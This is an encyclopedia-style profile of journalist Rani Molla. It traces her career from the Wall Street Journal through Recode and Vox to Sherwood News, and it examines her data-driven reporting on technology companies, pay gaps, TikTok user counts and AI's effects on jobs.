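# Rani Molla: career and reporting on technology, data and work

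## Career from the Wall Street Journal to Sherwood News

Rani Molla is an American journalist who covers business and technology, often through charts. She worked at the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, then at the technology site Recode and its sister site Vox. In 2024 she joined Sherwood News, a business and markets outlet owned by the trading platform Robinhood. Robinhood laid her off in June 2026.

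In many newsrooms, reporters write the stories and someone on another desk draws the charts. Molla started on the graphics side, as a visual journalist, and later got her own beat, a subject she covered regularly as a reporter. She covered the technology business and then work and offices, and she kept making the charts herself. Her career is of interest mainly because of this move from graphics to reporting. It is also of some interest because her employers funded journalism in quite different ways, and she twice lost a job when the owner wanted to fund it differently.

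### Training and first jobs

Molla graduated in 2008 from Oberlin College, a liberal arts college in Ohio. Oberlin had no journalism concentration at the time, and she learned the trade at the student newspaper, The Oberlin Review. "They just threw me out into the wild", she told the paper in a 2020 interview, *Rani Molla, OC ’08, Vox and Recode Data Journalist*. She then went to Columbia Journalism School in New York for a Master of Science with a concentration in data. By her account, the course involved a little coding and a lot of thinking about how to treat and chart data. She likes to call the degree a master's in data journalism.

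In the same interview she said she had held basically one job since graduate school, as a data reporter, a journalist who finds and supports stories by gathering and analysing figures. Her job titles varied more than that suggests. At the Wall Street Journal, Dow Jones's business daily, she was a visual journalist who reported with charts, maps and other graphics. At Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, she was a data columnist for Bloomberg Gadfly, a business commentary site that has since closed. As a columnist, she had to make arguments as well as good graphics.

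Both jobs came before March 2017. In those years she already covered subjects close to her later ones. A 2022 speaker biography from Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers, lists charts on people's growing internet addiction and the energy production behind life online.

### Recode and Vox

Technology journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg founded Recode in January 2014 to cover the business of Silicon Valley. They had just left Dow Jones, where they had run a similar site called All Things Digital. Vox Media, a digital publisher, bought Recode in May 2015.

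Molla joined Recode in March 2017 as its first data editor. *Recode hires data editor, politics and policy editor* (Roush, 2017), published on 9 March on Chris Roush's business journalism trade site, Talking Biz News, reported that she would start on 27 March. Her new boss, Dan Frommer, told staff that a simple chart often does more for a business story than hundreds of words. Her job covered code, data and graphics, for both the reporting and the finished stories. Recode also announced that it had hired Tony Romm to cover policy and politics, a subject Frommer had not planned to spend much time on before Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

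From here on, the names in her biographies get confusing because Vox Media, Vox and Recode are related. Vox Media is the company, and Vox is one of its sites, a general news site that specialises in explaining the news. Recode was a separate Vox Media site with its own web address and readers until May 2019, when the company folded it into Vox. Vox kept the Recode name as a label on its technology coverage until March 2023, when the company dropped it, saying that so many sub-brands confused readers.

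Molla worked at Vox Media from March 2017 to November 2023. Her biographies variously list this one period of employment under Recode, "Vox and Recode" or Vox. She was senior data reporter by February 2020, and Digital Content Next still listed her that way in 2022. By November 2023 she was a senior correspondent writing mostly about the future of work, including the failed return to the office and the union drive at Starbucks.

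In 2020, Molla told the Oberlin Review that she was a tech reporter who often used charts and graphics to make her point. The paper interviewed her ahead of a journalism symposium at Oberlin, her old college, where she was due to teach a data workshop with Aaron Zitner, an earlier Oberlin graduate and a news editor at the Wall Street Journal.

### The Netflix podcast

Her best-known work outside print was on *Land of the Giants*, a Vox Media podcast about how the biggest technology companies became powerful and what they do with that power. Jason Del Rey, Recode's senior commerce correspondent, hosted the first season, on Amazon, which ran from July to November 2019. Molla and Peter Kafka, Recode's executive editor, hosted the second, *The Netflix Effect*, which began in late June 2020.

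Kafka knew more about Netflix than Molla did. He had covered technology for more than 20 years and had first met Reed Hastings, the company's co-founder, as a junior staffer at Forbes, when Netflix was still mailing DVDs and nobody else at the magazine wanted to talk to Hastings. Molla explained in Discover Pods' interview with both hosts, *Hosts Peter Kafka and Rani Molla dish on Season 2*, that she began with old news stories and with books by Hastings, his co-founder Marc Randolph and Patty McCord, an early executive who later became an authority on personnel management.

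Molla said an especially important question for listeners was whether Netflix is fundamentally different from its competitors in its culture, business model or skill with technology, and whether the difference gives it an advantage. The season approached this in seven episodes, each on one theme, and she made clear that it was not a definitive history. The themes included the company's unusual internal culture, its fight with the video rental chain Blockbuster, its effect on Hollywood and its finances. Netflix's finances were in question in 2020 because it was spending heavily on original programmes and it was unclear how long it could continue.

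Kafka told Discover Pods that the hosts liked Netflix's emphasis on candour and transparency but found other parts of its culture unattractive and of little use to companies not full of type A personalities. Netflix believed its culture gave it an edge, and Kafka thought the company's record made this hard to dispute. That seems too generous, because Netflix was also early to streaming and spent heavily on programmes, and either could have produced the same record under a more ordinary culture. Kafka did suggest a better test, which was how the company would see itself during another long bad patch like the one in 2011.

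The new hosts started work on the season when Del Rey had finished or nearly finished his, so they could learn from him. They told Netflix what they were doing and sent a list of executives they wanted to interview, and the company helped make them available. Such access can tilt a series towards the company's version of events, but the hosts also interviewed competitors and critics. Molla described their method as trawling, in which they talked to everyone they could and then cut the material down. They constantly rearranged sections as they learned more.

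On 5 March 2020 Molla and Kafka interviewed Hastings and other executives in Los Angeles. Because of the pandemic, those were the last interviews they did in person, and they made the rest of the season from their homes, apart from a few quick visits to Vox's New York office to record. The pandemic also made the subject more topical. Netflix was one of the few companies doing well and was gaining many subscribers, as the Chicago public radio station WBEZ noted when it introduced its interview with the hosts, *The Rise of Netflix*. Nishat Kurwa, the executive producer, said the team could not have predicted in January how timely the story would be.

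The hard part for Molla was working in audio. Neither she nor her co-host, Kafka, had made a narrative podcast before. Years of going through data and company filings gave her a framework for the stories, she told Discover Pods, but listeners cannot look back at a figure as readers can, and too many figures would "bog down the audio". So she and Kafka had to be much choosier about numbers. Editing also took longer and involved a whole team, whereas an article usually has a writer and an editor.

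In 2021, the season won a Webby, one of the best-known prizes for online work, in the category for limited-series and special podcasts about entertainment. The Webby Awards' *Land of the Giants* page credits seven people: the two hosts, the showrunner Zachary Mack, the producer Bridget Armstrong, Kurwa, the editor Charlie Herman and the engineer Gautam Srikishan. The prize recognized a team's audio work, so it is little evidence of the quality of Molla's charts.

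### From Vox to Sherwood

Molla was among those laid off when Vox Media cut about 4% of its staff on 30 November 2023. *Senior correspondent Molla among the layoffs at Vox* (Roush, 2023) reported the news the same day. The cuts fell mainly on design and technology positions and on the Vox site. According to Fortune's *Yet another media company is laying off workers* (2023), a spokesperson blamed "turmoil" in the advertising industry and the growing volatility of the search and social platforms that online publishers rely on for readers. The company had already cut 7% of its workforce earlier that year.

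Public announcements suggest that Molla was out of a staff job for about ten weeks. *Molla, formerly of Vox, hired by Sherwood* (Roush, 2024) reported her hiring on 11 February 2024. The site opened that April with roughly three dozen employees, two dozen of them experienced journalists from places such as Bloomberg, the New York Times and Axios. *Robinhood's media arm Sherwood lays off some staff* (2025) attributes these figures to Axios.

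Robinhood is a brokerage whose customers use an app to trade shares, options and cryptocurrencies and to bet on events in prediction markets. It entered publishing in 2019 by buying MarketSnacks, a small company with a daily financial newsletter and podcast, and renamed the product Snacks. In 2023 it announced Sherwood, a much larger venture that built on Snacks. Robinhood had recruited Joshua Topolsky, a co-founder of the technology site The Verge, to run it. Like Molla, he had worked at both Bloomberg and Vox Media. Sherwood also publishes Chartr, a newsletter that uses data to tell stories about business and society, so Molla's experience making charts fit in with its work.

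Sherwood's owner, the brokerage Robinhood, does better when its customers trade more, and Sherwood covered what they trade, including crypto and prediction markets. A reader could reasonably wonder whether the site would report on Robinhood as toughly as on a rival, or whether its editors would come to favour stories that encourage trading. Molla covered technology and culture, which were some way from brokerage news, but the concern could still apply to her work because Robinhood's customers trade shares in technology companies.

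Robinhood set Sherwood up as a separate, wholly owned subsidiary with its own editor-in-chief. The promise was that Sherwood's content would stay editorially independent of Robinhood while the division brought in its own money from advertising and events, according to a summary by Katie Deighton of the Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Sherwood News is ending its website* (Roush, 2026). An arrangement like this can keep the owner away from individual articles if everyone sticks to it, but it gives the journalists no say over whether the owner keeps funding their work.

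On 16 June 2026 Robinhood announced that it would cut about 10% of its workforce, or roughly 290 people. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Robinhood announces it will reduce headcount by 10%*, reported that the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, wanted to avoid a "heavily-layered" organisation. Tenev told employees that the company had "never been stronger", and a regulatory filing that day showed record average daily trading volumes in shares, options and prediction markets for the month so far.

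Molla's name became public the next day. Roush (2026), in *Molla among the Sherwood layoffs*, and InvestmentNews' *Robinhood cuts Sherwood News staff in app content push* (2026) reported that she had lost her job as senior technology correspondent. She and two colleagues, business reporter Max Knoblauch and technology reporter Jon Keegan, had announced their layoffs on LinkedIn. Before the cuts, Sherwood's masthead had listed 28 people, 16 of them on the editorial team. The layoffs were Sherwood's second known round, after a smaller one in January 2025.

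Robinhood told InvestmentNews that Sherwood would now concentrate on its newsletters and on breaking news inside the Robinhood app, because that was where its readers were. Within a week, it was reported that the website would wind down, though Sherwood would continue as a brand. By 10 July, LoGiurato (2026) had written in *Robinhood's News Retreat* that the company had "gutted the newsroom". Vox Media had given a similar reason in 2023, when it partly blamed unreliable traffic from search and social platforms. Both owners were reacting to the difficulty of getting people to visit news websites, where most of Molla's work had appeared.

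In July 2026, several weeks after her job there had ended, her author page at Sherwood News still described her as a senior correspondent on "the intersection of technology and culture" who "also makes charts".

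## How she reports with data and charts

Molla told The Oberlin Review in 2020 that she sometimes goes through data until something looks worth reporting, and sometimes picks a topic and looks for data on it. The next steps are much the same either way. She settles on a question about a business and gets relevant figures from a public dataset, a company or a researcher. She cuts them down to one comparison that readers can take in quickly and charts it. She then uses interviews and background to fill in what the figures leave out, such as why something happened.

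### From a spreadsheet to a story

Molla describes the early steps in most detail when discussing her plans for the Oberlin workshop. She thought of using Federal Election Commission records, which list donations to American election candidates over thousands of lines. She would ask which technology companies her readers cared about, pull out the donors who worked there, and sort them to see who gave the most and the least, whereas most people would just want the totals. All of this can be done in Excel. The choice of companies matters most because it narrows a huge file about politics to the donors at a few employers. But these are employees' personal donations, and a careless reporter could credit them to the company in a headline.

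For any dataset, Molla asks what the source is, how someone collected it and what that person might have intended. *Picture This*, an October 2013 profile in Jackalope Magazine, gives an early example from her time at the technology site GigaOM. The Washington Post had published a chart of Netflix use rising since the start of that month's government shutdown, which implied that idle officials were at home watching films. Molla pulled up a graph going back to November 2012, which showed that Netflix use had been climbing all along and that the shutdown spike was one of many. Because the Post's chart started too late to show this, its story could be wrong even if all its figures were correct.

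In that interview, she advised putting a note under any chart that simplifies its data, explaining how. She also said that "nobody can argue with numbers" and that people should "be skeptical of everything", two statements that are in tension. By 2020 she was more careful, telling The Oberlin Review that people can misuse data like anything else, but that it still has a little more authority than anecdotes. That seems right, though the authority is also a risk, because readers who would dismiss one worker's complaint about pay may well accept a chart based on a poor sample.

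Molla tends to prefer plain design. She said in 2020 that journalists often make information look as complicated as it was to find, partly to show how much work they did. She would rather publish a readable PNG image than an interactive graphic that fewer people will understand. She also thinks the idea has to come before the format, and told Jackalope Magazine that "a bad story still sucks" however slick the diagram.

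### Frommer's case for charts

Dan Frommer, the editor who hired Molla at Recode, was already arguing for charts before she arrived. He took over as editor-in-chief in early 2016, and that May he told Poynter (2016), a site about journalism, that he wanted more short posts and wanted reporters to put their scoops in a wider context. Charts could help with both, and if a reporter could tell a big story in "100 words and a chart", he saw no reason to do it any other way.

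Ten months later, in a note to staff on hiring Molla, Frommer made the same case more strongly. According to Roush, he wrote that for many business stories a simple chart is "much better, more interesting, and more dramatic" than hundreds of words, and that Recode therefore needed to be "great at this". The argument works best when the news is a comparison, such as one company overtaking another or a gap getting smaller, because in prose readers have to hold several numbers in their heads to see it. Charts are much worse at explaining why the gap got smaller, and Frommer claimed only that they were better for "many" stories.

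Molla's own biographies joke that she also writes text. Ragan's *Rani Molla*, from her time as Recode's data editor, lists her tools as charts, images, maps "and sometimes even text". Her later Vox author page, *Rani Molla*, describes her speciality as making information accessible through charts, "though she also types a lot of words".

### Who owns what in big media

The Vox page gives one example of that speciality, a chart of the American media industry. The What Kept Me Up blog post *Who Owns What in The Ever-changing World of Media* reproduces the chart and credits it to Molla and Peter Kafka, later her co-host on the Netflix podcast. They first published it on Recode in January 2018 and kept updating it.

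The chart showed who owned what in big media as the old split between studios and distributors was breaking down. Studios used to make programmes and sell them to pay-TV distributors, which sold them to viewers. By 2018, according to the introduction reprinted in Widescreen Review's *Here’s Who Owns Everything In Big Media Today* (2018), Netflix was making its own programmes and selling them directly to viewers, while AT&T, a distributor, wanted to merge with the studio owner Time Warner. The chart sorted distributors, content companies and internet video companies by their main lines of business and by market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares.

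Molla told The Oberlin Review that the chart grew out of many earlier stories about individual media companies, as she tried to keep track of which ones owned or worked with others. She used the chart, which contained no scoop, as a reference guide in her own reporting and called it "resource journalism". People in the industry used it too. RBR+TVBR, a broadcasting trade site, reproduced it in *A Snapshot Of ‘Big Media’ … At Least For Now* and advised readers to print and save a copy because the industry would soon look different. The article highlighted Comcast's spread across content and distribution and called Netflix a large outlier.

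Updating the chart became part of the work as the industry changed. Recode's introduction to a later edition covered Amazon's plan to buy the film studio MGM for $8.5 billion, including debt. By then AT&T had bought Time Warner and started getting out of the business, a reversal missing from the 2018 version.

Market capitalisation was a convenient way to size the companies, because it is public and changes daily, but it measures what investors expect a whole company to earn. Netflix can look enormous next to a studio with a bigger film library. Amazon's value includes its shops and its cloud computing business, so its size on such a chart is a poor guide to its importance in television. Still, anyone can look up a share price or check who owns a studio, whereas readers of the next two examples, from newsrooms where Molla worked, largely had to take a private company's word for the figures.

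### Pay in technology jobs

In April 2019 Recode reported that, compared with white and Asian men in technology jobs, white and Asian women were paid 3% less, Latina women 9% less and Black women 11% less. A simple bar chart suits this comparison because all three gaps are measured from the same baseline.

The figures came from an annual report on pay by Hired, a company that matches job-seekers with employers. The report drew on more than 420,000 interview requests and job offers, involving 10,000 companies and 98,000 job-seekers. Hired said the overall pay gap for the same job at the same company had narrowed from 4% to 3%, which it called the first progress in two years.

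Hired could see what employers offer men and women for the same job, which most researchers can't. But "paid" is a loose word for this, because Hired's method notes for its 2021 edition define the wage gap as a difference in the salary an employer offered after an interview. The figures include only base pay, not shares and bonuses, which can be a large part of pay in technology. Comparing people in the same job also cannot capture the effect of women holding fewer of the best-paid jobs.

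The breakdown by race, the most striking part of Recode's comparison, probably had the weakest support. Zipkin (2019) wrote in Entrepreneur that all 98,000 job-seekers had filled in Hired's optional survey. That seems unlikely given the 2021 notes, which list just over 2,000 responses to the optional survey that asked about race, out of more than 245,000 job-seekers. If the 2019 survey had a similar response rate, the figures for Latina and Black women came from a small group who chose to answer.

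Black men were also offered about 9% less than white and Asian men, according to Brit + Co's account of the same report. So Black men face most of the 11% gap that Black women face, but a chart comparing only women with white and Asian men would not show this.

An average can also hide differences by experience. Recode had used Hired's data a year earlier, and Fortune's *Bridging the Gap on Equal Pay Day* (2018) repeated the finding that women in their first two years in a technology role received 98% of what men did, while those with seven to ten years' experience were offered only 93%. Fortune described the 2018 study's sample as 420,000 requests and offers and about 98,000 candidates, the same figures Zipkin gave for the 2019 study. Perhaps Hired reused an old description or the two reports shared data. Either would be a reason to give little weight to a one-point improvement between them.

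### Counting TikTok's American users

In September 2025, the software company Oracle looked likely to take some control of TikTok's American business. Sherwood News' *By some measures, TikTok has grown bigger than Facebook or Instagram* covered what was at stake for competitors such as Snap and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One obvious question was how many Americans used each app.

Meta no longer published user numbers for each of its services, and TikTok, whose owner ByteDance is private, had last given an American figure, 170 million monthly users, in March 2024. So Sherwood asked Similarweb, which sells estimates of how people use websites and apps. Similarweb estimated that TikTok had 183 million monthly active users in the United States in August 2025, compared with 169 million for Instagram and 157 million for Facebook.

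A monthly active user is someone who uses a service at least once in a given month. A person who opened TikTok once in August counts the same as one who watched it for hours every day. Similarweb counted use of the iOS and Android apps, which leaves out people who visit only through a web browser. Facebook had a small lead over TikTok among web visitors, on both computers and phones, though Sherwood noted that those audiences were smaller than the apps'.

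These numbers are estimates because Similarweb cannot see TikTok's or Meta's own records. Apple's privacy restrictions make iPhone use especially hard to track, so DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025), which ranked social apps worldwide using another data firm's figures, left iPhones out. That omission is tolerable worldwide, where about three quarters of smartphones run Android, but much less so in the United States, where iPhones are far more common.

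Similarweb's estimates also don't quite match TikTok's own count. Similarweb put TikTok at 183 million users, up 16% in a year, which implies about 158 million in August 2024. TikTok had claimed 170 million five months earlier. The two may define a user differently, or one may be wrong. Comparing Similarweb's 183 million with TikTok's 170 million would therefore give a misleading growth rate, and it is safer to compare Similarweb's figures only with one another.

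Comparing the apps within Similarweb's data removes some of the problem, because undercounting every app by the same proportion wouldn't change their order. Errors that affect one app more than another could change it, and TikTok's lead over Instagram was only about 8%. If Similarweb's figure was 4% too high for TikTok and 4% too low for Instagram, the two apps would be level. The article gives no margin of error. TikTok's lead over Facebook was about 17%, so it would take larger errors to erase it.

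Facebook was ahead in daily use, however. Similarweb estimated that 107 million Americans used the Facebook app on a given day, against 102 million for TikTok. That is about 68% of Facebook's monthly users and 56% of TikTok's, so Facebook's users came back more regularly, although TikTok reached more people over the month. The qualification "by some measures" in Sherwood's headline was therefore fair.

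The ranking also depends on the place and the platforms compared. TheWrap's *The State of Social Media* (2025) reported estimates from Sensor Tower, another data firm, that Facebook had 2.11 billion monthly users worldwide, about twice as many as TikTok. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of American adults, found that the most popular platform was YouTube, which Sherwood's headline comparison did not include.

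The data show that TikTok's app probably had the widest monthly reach of the three in the United States that August. This was enough to support Sherwood's main point, that whoever ended up owning the American business would get a very large audience. Measuring advertising revenue or time spent would require other figures, and user counts could not predict what people would do under a new owner.

### Figures from firms with something to sell

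The main weakness of this approach is that the companies supplying the numbers often have a commercial interest in them. Hired makes its money from recruitment, and a widely reported study of fair pay is good publicity. Similarweb sells data, so an exclusive in a business publication advertises its product. Even if its figures are accurate, a company can choose what to measure, when to release the results and which ones to emphasize. Molla's later stories on AI jobs, which used figures from LinkedIn and job postings, raise the same concern.

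Outsiders also can't check much of the work. In Xconomy's *Some Cause for Optimism in Hired’s Research on Gender Wage Gap* (2017), Kirkpatrick, speaking for Hired, said that reporters would ask which company had paid a woman 80% less than an equally qualified man in the same role. "We're never going to give that data out," she said. This was understandable, because the employers in the data were Hired's clients, but it meant that a reporter could not ask the employer whether there was another explanation.

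Reporters can reduce the problem by naming the source, so readers can consider its motives, and by giving the month, so they can compare the figure with later ones. Sherwood did both and explained why it had gone to Similarweb. It also chose its question before looking for data, whereas Hired decided what its annual report would measure. Interviews with outsiders can also help, though an analyst who relies on the same estimates adds little. Sherwood's short article quoted no outsiders.

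A second source with different interests is a stronger check. Pew is a nonprofit with no app data to sell, so it would be useful to know whether its survey results broadly agree with Similarweb's. They won't match exactly, because Pew asks adults what they use and Similarweb estimates activity in apps.

Often, though, the company's figure is the only one available. Meta had stopped publishing the numbers Sherwood wanted, and few people outside a recruitment company see thousands of salary offers. Without such data, readers would mostly have to rely on what TikTok, Meta and employers chose to disclose, and those companies also have commercial interests.

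## Reporting on work and on AI in the workplace

By 2023 Molla's beat at Vox was work. Her author page there, *Rani Molla*, mentions stories about the return to the office, the Starbucks union, burnout that outlasted the worst of the pandemic, and bosses who worked remotely but wanted their staff in the office. Most of these stories are about how much say employees have over where, when and on what terms they work. In 2023 she also wrote about how generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request, might affect employees' jobs.

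### Offices, unions and strikes

During the strikes of summer 2023, Molla wrote "A UPS strike would have been worse than you think", about the parcel carrier's negotiations with the Teamsters union. She argued that people's reliance on delivery had given the union a lot more leverage. That makes sense, because a strike costs an employer more when customers can't easily do without the service. This leverage is limited, though, because customers who see a strike coming can send their parcels with a competitor, and if they stay there, the union's members lose work.

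"Workers are mad as hell this summer" covered everyone from actors to delivery drivers. Molla set out to explain why 2023 was "a perfect storm for strikes". Anger is only part of an explanation, because union contracts run for fixed terms and several big ones can happen to expire in the same few months.

Her articles on remote work took the employees' side more openly. In "Don't schedule meetings after 4 pm" she called the loosening of the nine-to-five day a good thing, and in another piece she described small technology companies using remote work to compete with big ones. She also wrote about Tulsa, Oklahoma, where remote workers could get paid to move, and concluded that they came for the cash and stayed for the community. But a reporter in Tulsa will mostly meet the people who stayed, and those who took the money and left might give a different account.

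### ChatGPT and the cover letter

In March 2023 Molla wrote about job seekers who were using ChatGPT to write their cover letters. She began with Grace, a land-use planner who gave the software a job description and some of her qualifications, quickly edited the "adequate" letter it produced, and got the job. Grace doubted the letter had helped. "I think they just looked at my resume," she told Molla, according to the text reposted on the blog of Jonathan Low, a management consultant.

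The article cites an online survey by Resume Builder, a job service site, which found that nearly half of current and recent job seekers were using ChatGPT for résumés or cover letters. (Low's summary rounds this up to half.) That share is surprisingly high given that ChatGPT was only a few months old, but people who answer a résumé site's online survey may well be keener on such tools than most job seekers.

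Molla had more trouble finding out how many employers wanted a cover letter. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management told her that "most" professional jobs still asked for one. Recruiters put the share at 10 or 20%, and in data from the job site Indeed, only 2% of listings mentioned one. She reported all three estimates and said the true extent was unclear. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. An employer can expect a letter without mentioning it in the listing, and a recruiter for technology companies, where letters were already rare, will see few requests.

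Alonso also estimated that two-thirds of hiring managers only checked that the applicant had included a letter. Applicants therefore had to write a letter that few people would read but that was risky to leave out. Molla tried ChatGPT herself and got a "not terrible" letter. She thought cover letters were "arguably unnecessary" and that there were many good alternatives. Her sources suggested portfolios, short emails to the employer and referrals.

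### Workers who chose AI

The April article had a much more cheerful headline. Simon Willison, a software developer, linked to it on 10 April in *AI is flooding the workplace, and workers love it* (Willison, 2023) because it mentioned a pottery project he had helped his wife with. He had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to work out how to chart the temperature of a cooling microwave kiln from a video of a thermometer. Low (2023), in *Why Many Leaders And Workers Think Generative AI Will Make Work Better*, credits text containing the same anecdote to Molla, which confirms that she wrote the article.

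Most of the people she interviewed used AI to get rid of tasks they disliked. A filmmaker generated pictures for pitch decks instead of scrolling through stock images, and a product designer used ChatGPT to fill in the text in app prototypes. Others used AI to take on more work. Stephanie Yamkovenko's small marketing team at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit and OpenAI partner, wrote more social media copy for a product launch and got ten times its usual traffic.

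None of them thought AI was a real danger to their own job. Somnath Banerjee, a data scientist at an investment firm, said that an engineer who finishes two weeks' work in two days still has "two years of work waiting". The optimistic case depends on that demand. If employers want much more work when it becomes cheaper, they will keep their staff, but if they want about the same amount, they will need fewer people. Demand for software may well grow that much. Demand for social media copy seems more likely to stay about the same, because ten times the traffic for one organisation usually means less attention for others.

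Molla had interviewed people who liked the tools enough to start using them, and her claim was more careful than the headline. She wrote only that Americans who had "chosen to deploy this technology at work seem to like it". She also quoted a 3D artist who had complained on Reddit that the image generator Midjourney had reduced the job to prompting and retouching. The artist was still employed but had lost the part of the work that mattered most to them.

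Molla also cited a study by the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI, which estimated that large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, could affect most of the tasks done by half of all workers. She warned that OpenAI had an interest in hyping its own technology, and noted that the researchers did not predict that AI would fully automate these jobs. In her view, nobody knew exactly how AI would affect work, though a section heading, "Why AI probably won't take our jobs", was somewhat optimistic.

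Molla wrote in the article that over 40% of Americans were already using generative AI at work in January 2023, a figure that looks wrong in hindsight. Three years later, Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) reported that Gallup had found half of American employees using AI at work, a new high. Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 employees that February, and only 13% of them used AI daily. It is hard to believe that use was almost as common when ChatGPT was two months old. The earlier survey probably had an unrepresentative sample or counted people who had tried the software once.

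### The rush to become an AI expert

By June 2023 technology companies were laying people off and holding down pay, except for people who worked on AI. Molla described the reaction in "Scared tech workers are scrambling to reinvent themselves as AI experts", which Low (2023) reposted in *Why Worried Tech Workers Rebranding Themselves As "AI Experts"*. Her central example was Zac Brown, a 28-year-old software engineer who was getting much less interest from employers than he was used to. He decided that his résumé should have included the AI work he had already done.

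Salary.com, a pay data site, counted 1.1 million job postings seeking AI-related skills in the year to 31 May 2023, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But a posting that asks for AI skills isn't necessarily for an AI job, and employers had the same reason as Brown to add the term. Without the total number of postings, a reader also can't tell how much of the market had changed.

The pay figures were more persuasive because several sources found that AI workers earned more. Payscale, which sells pay software, found that people with AI skills earned on average 27% more than typical technology workers. The career site Levels.fyi put median pay at $243,500 for AI engineers and $166,750 for other engineers, a gap of 46%. The two gaps differ partly because Payscale included anyone with AI skills, while Levels.fyi compared only engineers. Neither figure shows that learning AI would raise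 someone's pay by that much, since AI specialists may also have better degrees or work at richer companies.

Molla was fairly sceptical that workers could quickly reinvent themselves. Brown told her that people learn the skills by working on AI systems, which is hard to arrange when companies can hire someone who already has those skills. Molla also wrote about Alexander Whedon, whom Meta had laid off despite his AI expertise, though he was earning more as a freelancer.

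### The head of AI

"The hottest new job is 'head of AI' and nobody knows what they do" followed on 19 July. A head of AI is the executive responsible for a company's use of AI, with duties ranging from building it into products to teaching colleagues how to use it. According to a summary by the computing society ACM (2023), the position had hardly existed outside the technology industry a few years earlier, but some of America's best-known companies now had one. Molla noted that a move into the job could look opportunistic.

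LinkedIn told Molla that the number of Americans in AI leadership roles had tripled in five years. WorkLife's *With the rise of the chief AI officer, it's time to examine 'czar' culture* quoted a later LinkedIn report, which found in November 2023 that "head of AI" positions had also tripled in five years but had grown only 13% since December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, so on these figures growth had, if anything, slowed. The two LinkedIn counts may not cover the same countries or titles, but most of the rise seems to have come before the excitement about ChatGPT.

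Another count suggests the opposite. Fortune (2024) reported that 122 AI chiefs and vice presidents joined a forum on the company reviews site Glassdoor in 2023, compared with 19 the year before. But joining a forum is a poor measure of hiring, and the numbers are tiny.

Molla's sources also disagreed about whether the job needed a technologist. Companies could choose someone who had worked on AI for years or someone who had discovered it through ChatGPT. Conor Grennan, the dean of students at New York University's business school and an enthusiastic user in her April article, had recently also become the school's head of generative AI. NYU Stern's *Dean of Students Conor Grennan interview* quotes the passage in which he compared the role to a chief learning officer, whose work is getting people to use AI well. Someone with his background could do that, but a technical background counts for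 much more in judging whether a supplier's model is reliable enough to put in a product.

A year later, David Mathison, who runs a conference for chief AI officers, said in Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the CAIO* that chief executives and heads of personnel still didn't really know what they wanted. He estimated that there were about 1,000 chief AI officers in June 2024.

Peter Krensky, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, told Molla he estimated that a quarter of Fortune 2000 companies had an AI leader and expected about 80% to have one a year later. That would be a rise from 500 companies to 1,600, slightly more growth in one year than LinkedIn had found in five.

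In Gartner's own poll of more than 1,800 executives the following June, 54% of organisations had a head of AI or another leader who coordinated AI projects, Communications of the ACM reported. That was well short of Krensky's 80%, but he was talking about very large companies. The poll presumably also covered smaller organisations, which have less need for such a post, and that would lower its figure. But Gartner used a broad definition, and 88% of the leaders it counted were not called chief AI officer, so only about 6% of all the organisations had someone with that title. Krensky was probably too optimistic, since large companies would have had to be far ahead of the rest to reach 80%.

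One reason may be that companies chose to divide the work. Axios' *AI's hot new job now belongs to everyone* (2024) reported that by February 2024, many organisations had decided AI was too important and complicated to leave to one executive. Some couldn't find a candidate with all the skills they wanted.

The newest count is much higher. The Substack newsletter stormking cites a study of chief executives in which 76% of organisations reported having a chief AI officer, up from 26% the year before. If that is right, Krensky's forecast roughly came true, but later than he expected. However, half of all organisations probably did not recruit a new executive within a year. Gartner had already found many AI leaders without the title, and a company can promote or retitle one of them without hiring anybody.

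### Three years later

Molla ended the July article with her own judgement that AI was a very big deal whose effects would unfold over many years. She gave no date or measure, so almost nothing that happened by 2026 could have proved her wrong. Evidence since then suggests that the pace has varied a lot from one part of working life to another.

In most occupations, the measured effect of AI on jobs has been slow to appear. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots were likely to matter and linked their answers to employment records. Chatbots were already widespread and most employers encouraged them, but the effects on the labour market were small. This is better evidence than interviews with enthusiasts, because the records include people who didn't care for the tools. But the surveys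 ended in 2024, and AI has become far more capable since.

More recent evidence is mixed, but less reassuring for workers. A July 2026 report from Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) concluded that AI was changing tasks more than eliminating whole jobs. It cited a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations used AI and 81% had seen no measurable effect on their profits. In Gallup's February survey, employees whose organisations had adopted AI were more likely than others to report staffing changes, which included both increases and cuts.

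Technology workers have had a harder time, and Molla's June article holds up well for them. The Daily Upside's *Grads Get Rude Welcome from Job Market Battered by AI-Fueled Tech Layoffs* reported in May 2026 that the industry had cut more than 111,000 jobs since January. Meta had let go 10% of its staff while moving 7,000 people into AI work. The following month the Los Angeles Times, quoted in Slashdot's *IT Workers Are Now Struggling to Find Work, as 'Picky' Companies Demand AI Skills*, described a "tiny group" with unprecedented pay packages for AI skills and many others who couldn't find work. The divide that Molla saw in 2023 had widened. Some companies, such as Cisco, were cutting jobs as they shifted spending to AI, so the layoffs don't show that AI was doing the work of the people who left.

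Cover letters changed much faster. A good one used to take hours, so sending it showed that an applicant was serious. The economist Judd Kessler told Fortune (2026) that generative AI had made this signal, which once took a lot of effort, very easy to send. Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, cited a study of more than 5 million letters on the job site Freelancer.com as confirmation. In LeadDev's *Cover letters used to mean something* (2025), hiring managers and recruiters said the letters now looked so alike that they were virtually meaningless.

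This complicates Molla's March article, which treated the cover letter mainly as a chore that AI could do for people. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert also studied Freelancer.com and found that, before large language models, freelancers who wrote strong letters earned significantly more when hired. According to LeadDev, they estimated that wages on the site were now about 5% lower and hiring 1.5% lower. Each applicant saves time by using ChatGPT, but once everyone does, the best candidates lose a way to stand out. Freelance clients choose largely from written pitches, so the loss is probably smaller for salaried jobs, where Alonso thought most managers weren't judging the letters anyway.

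### AI at Sherwood News

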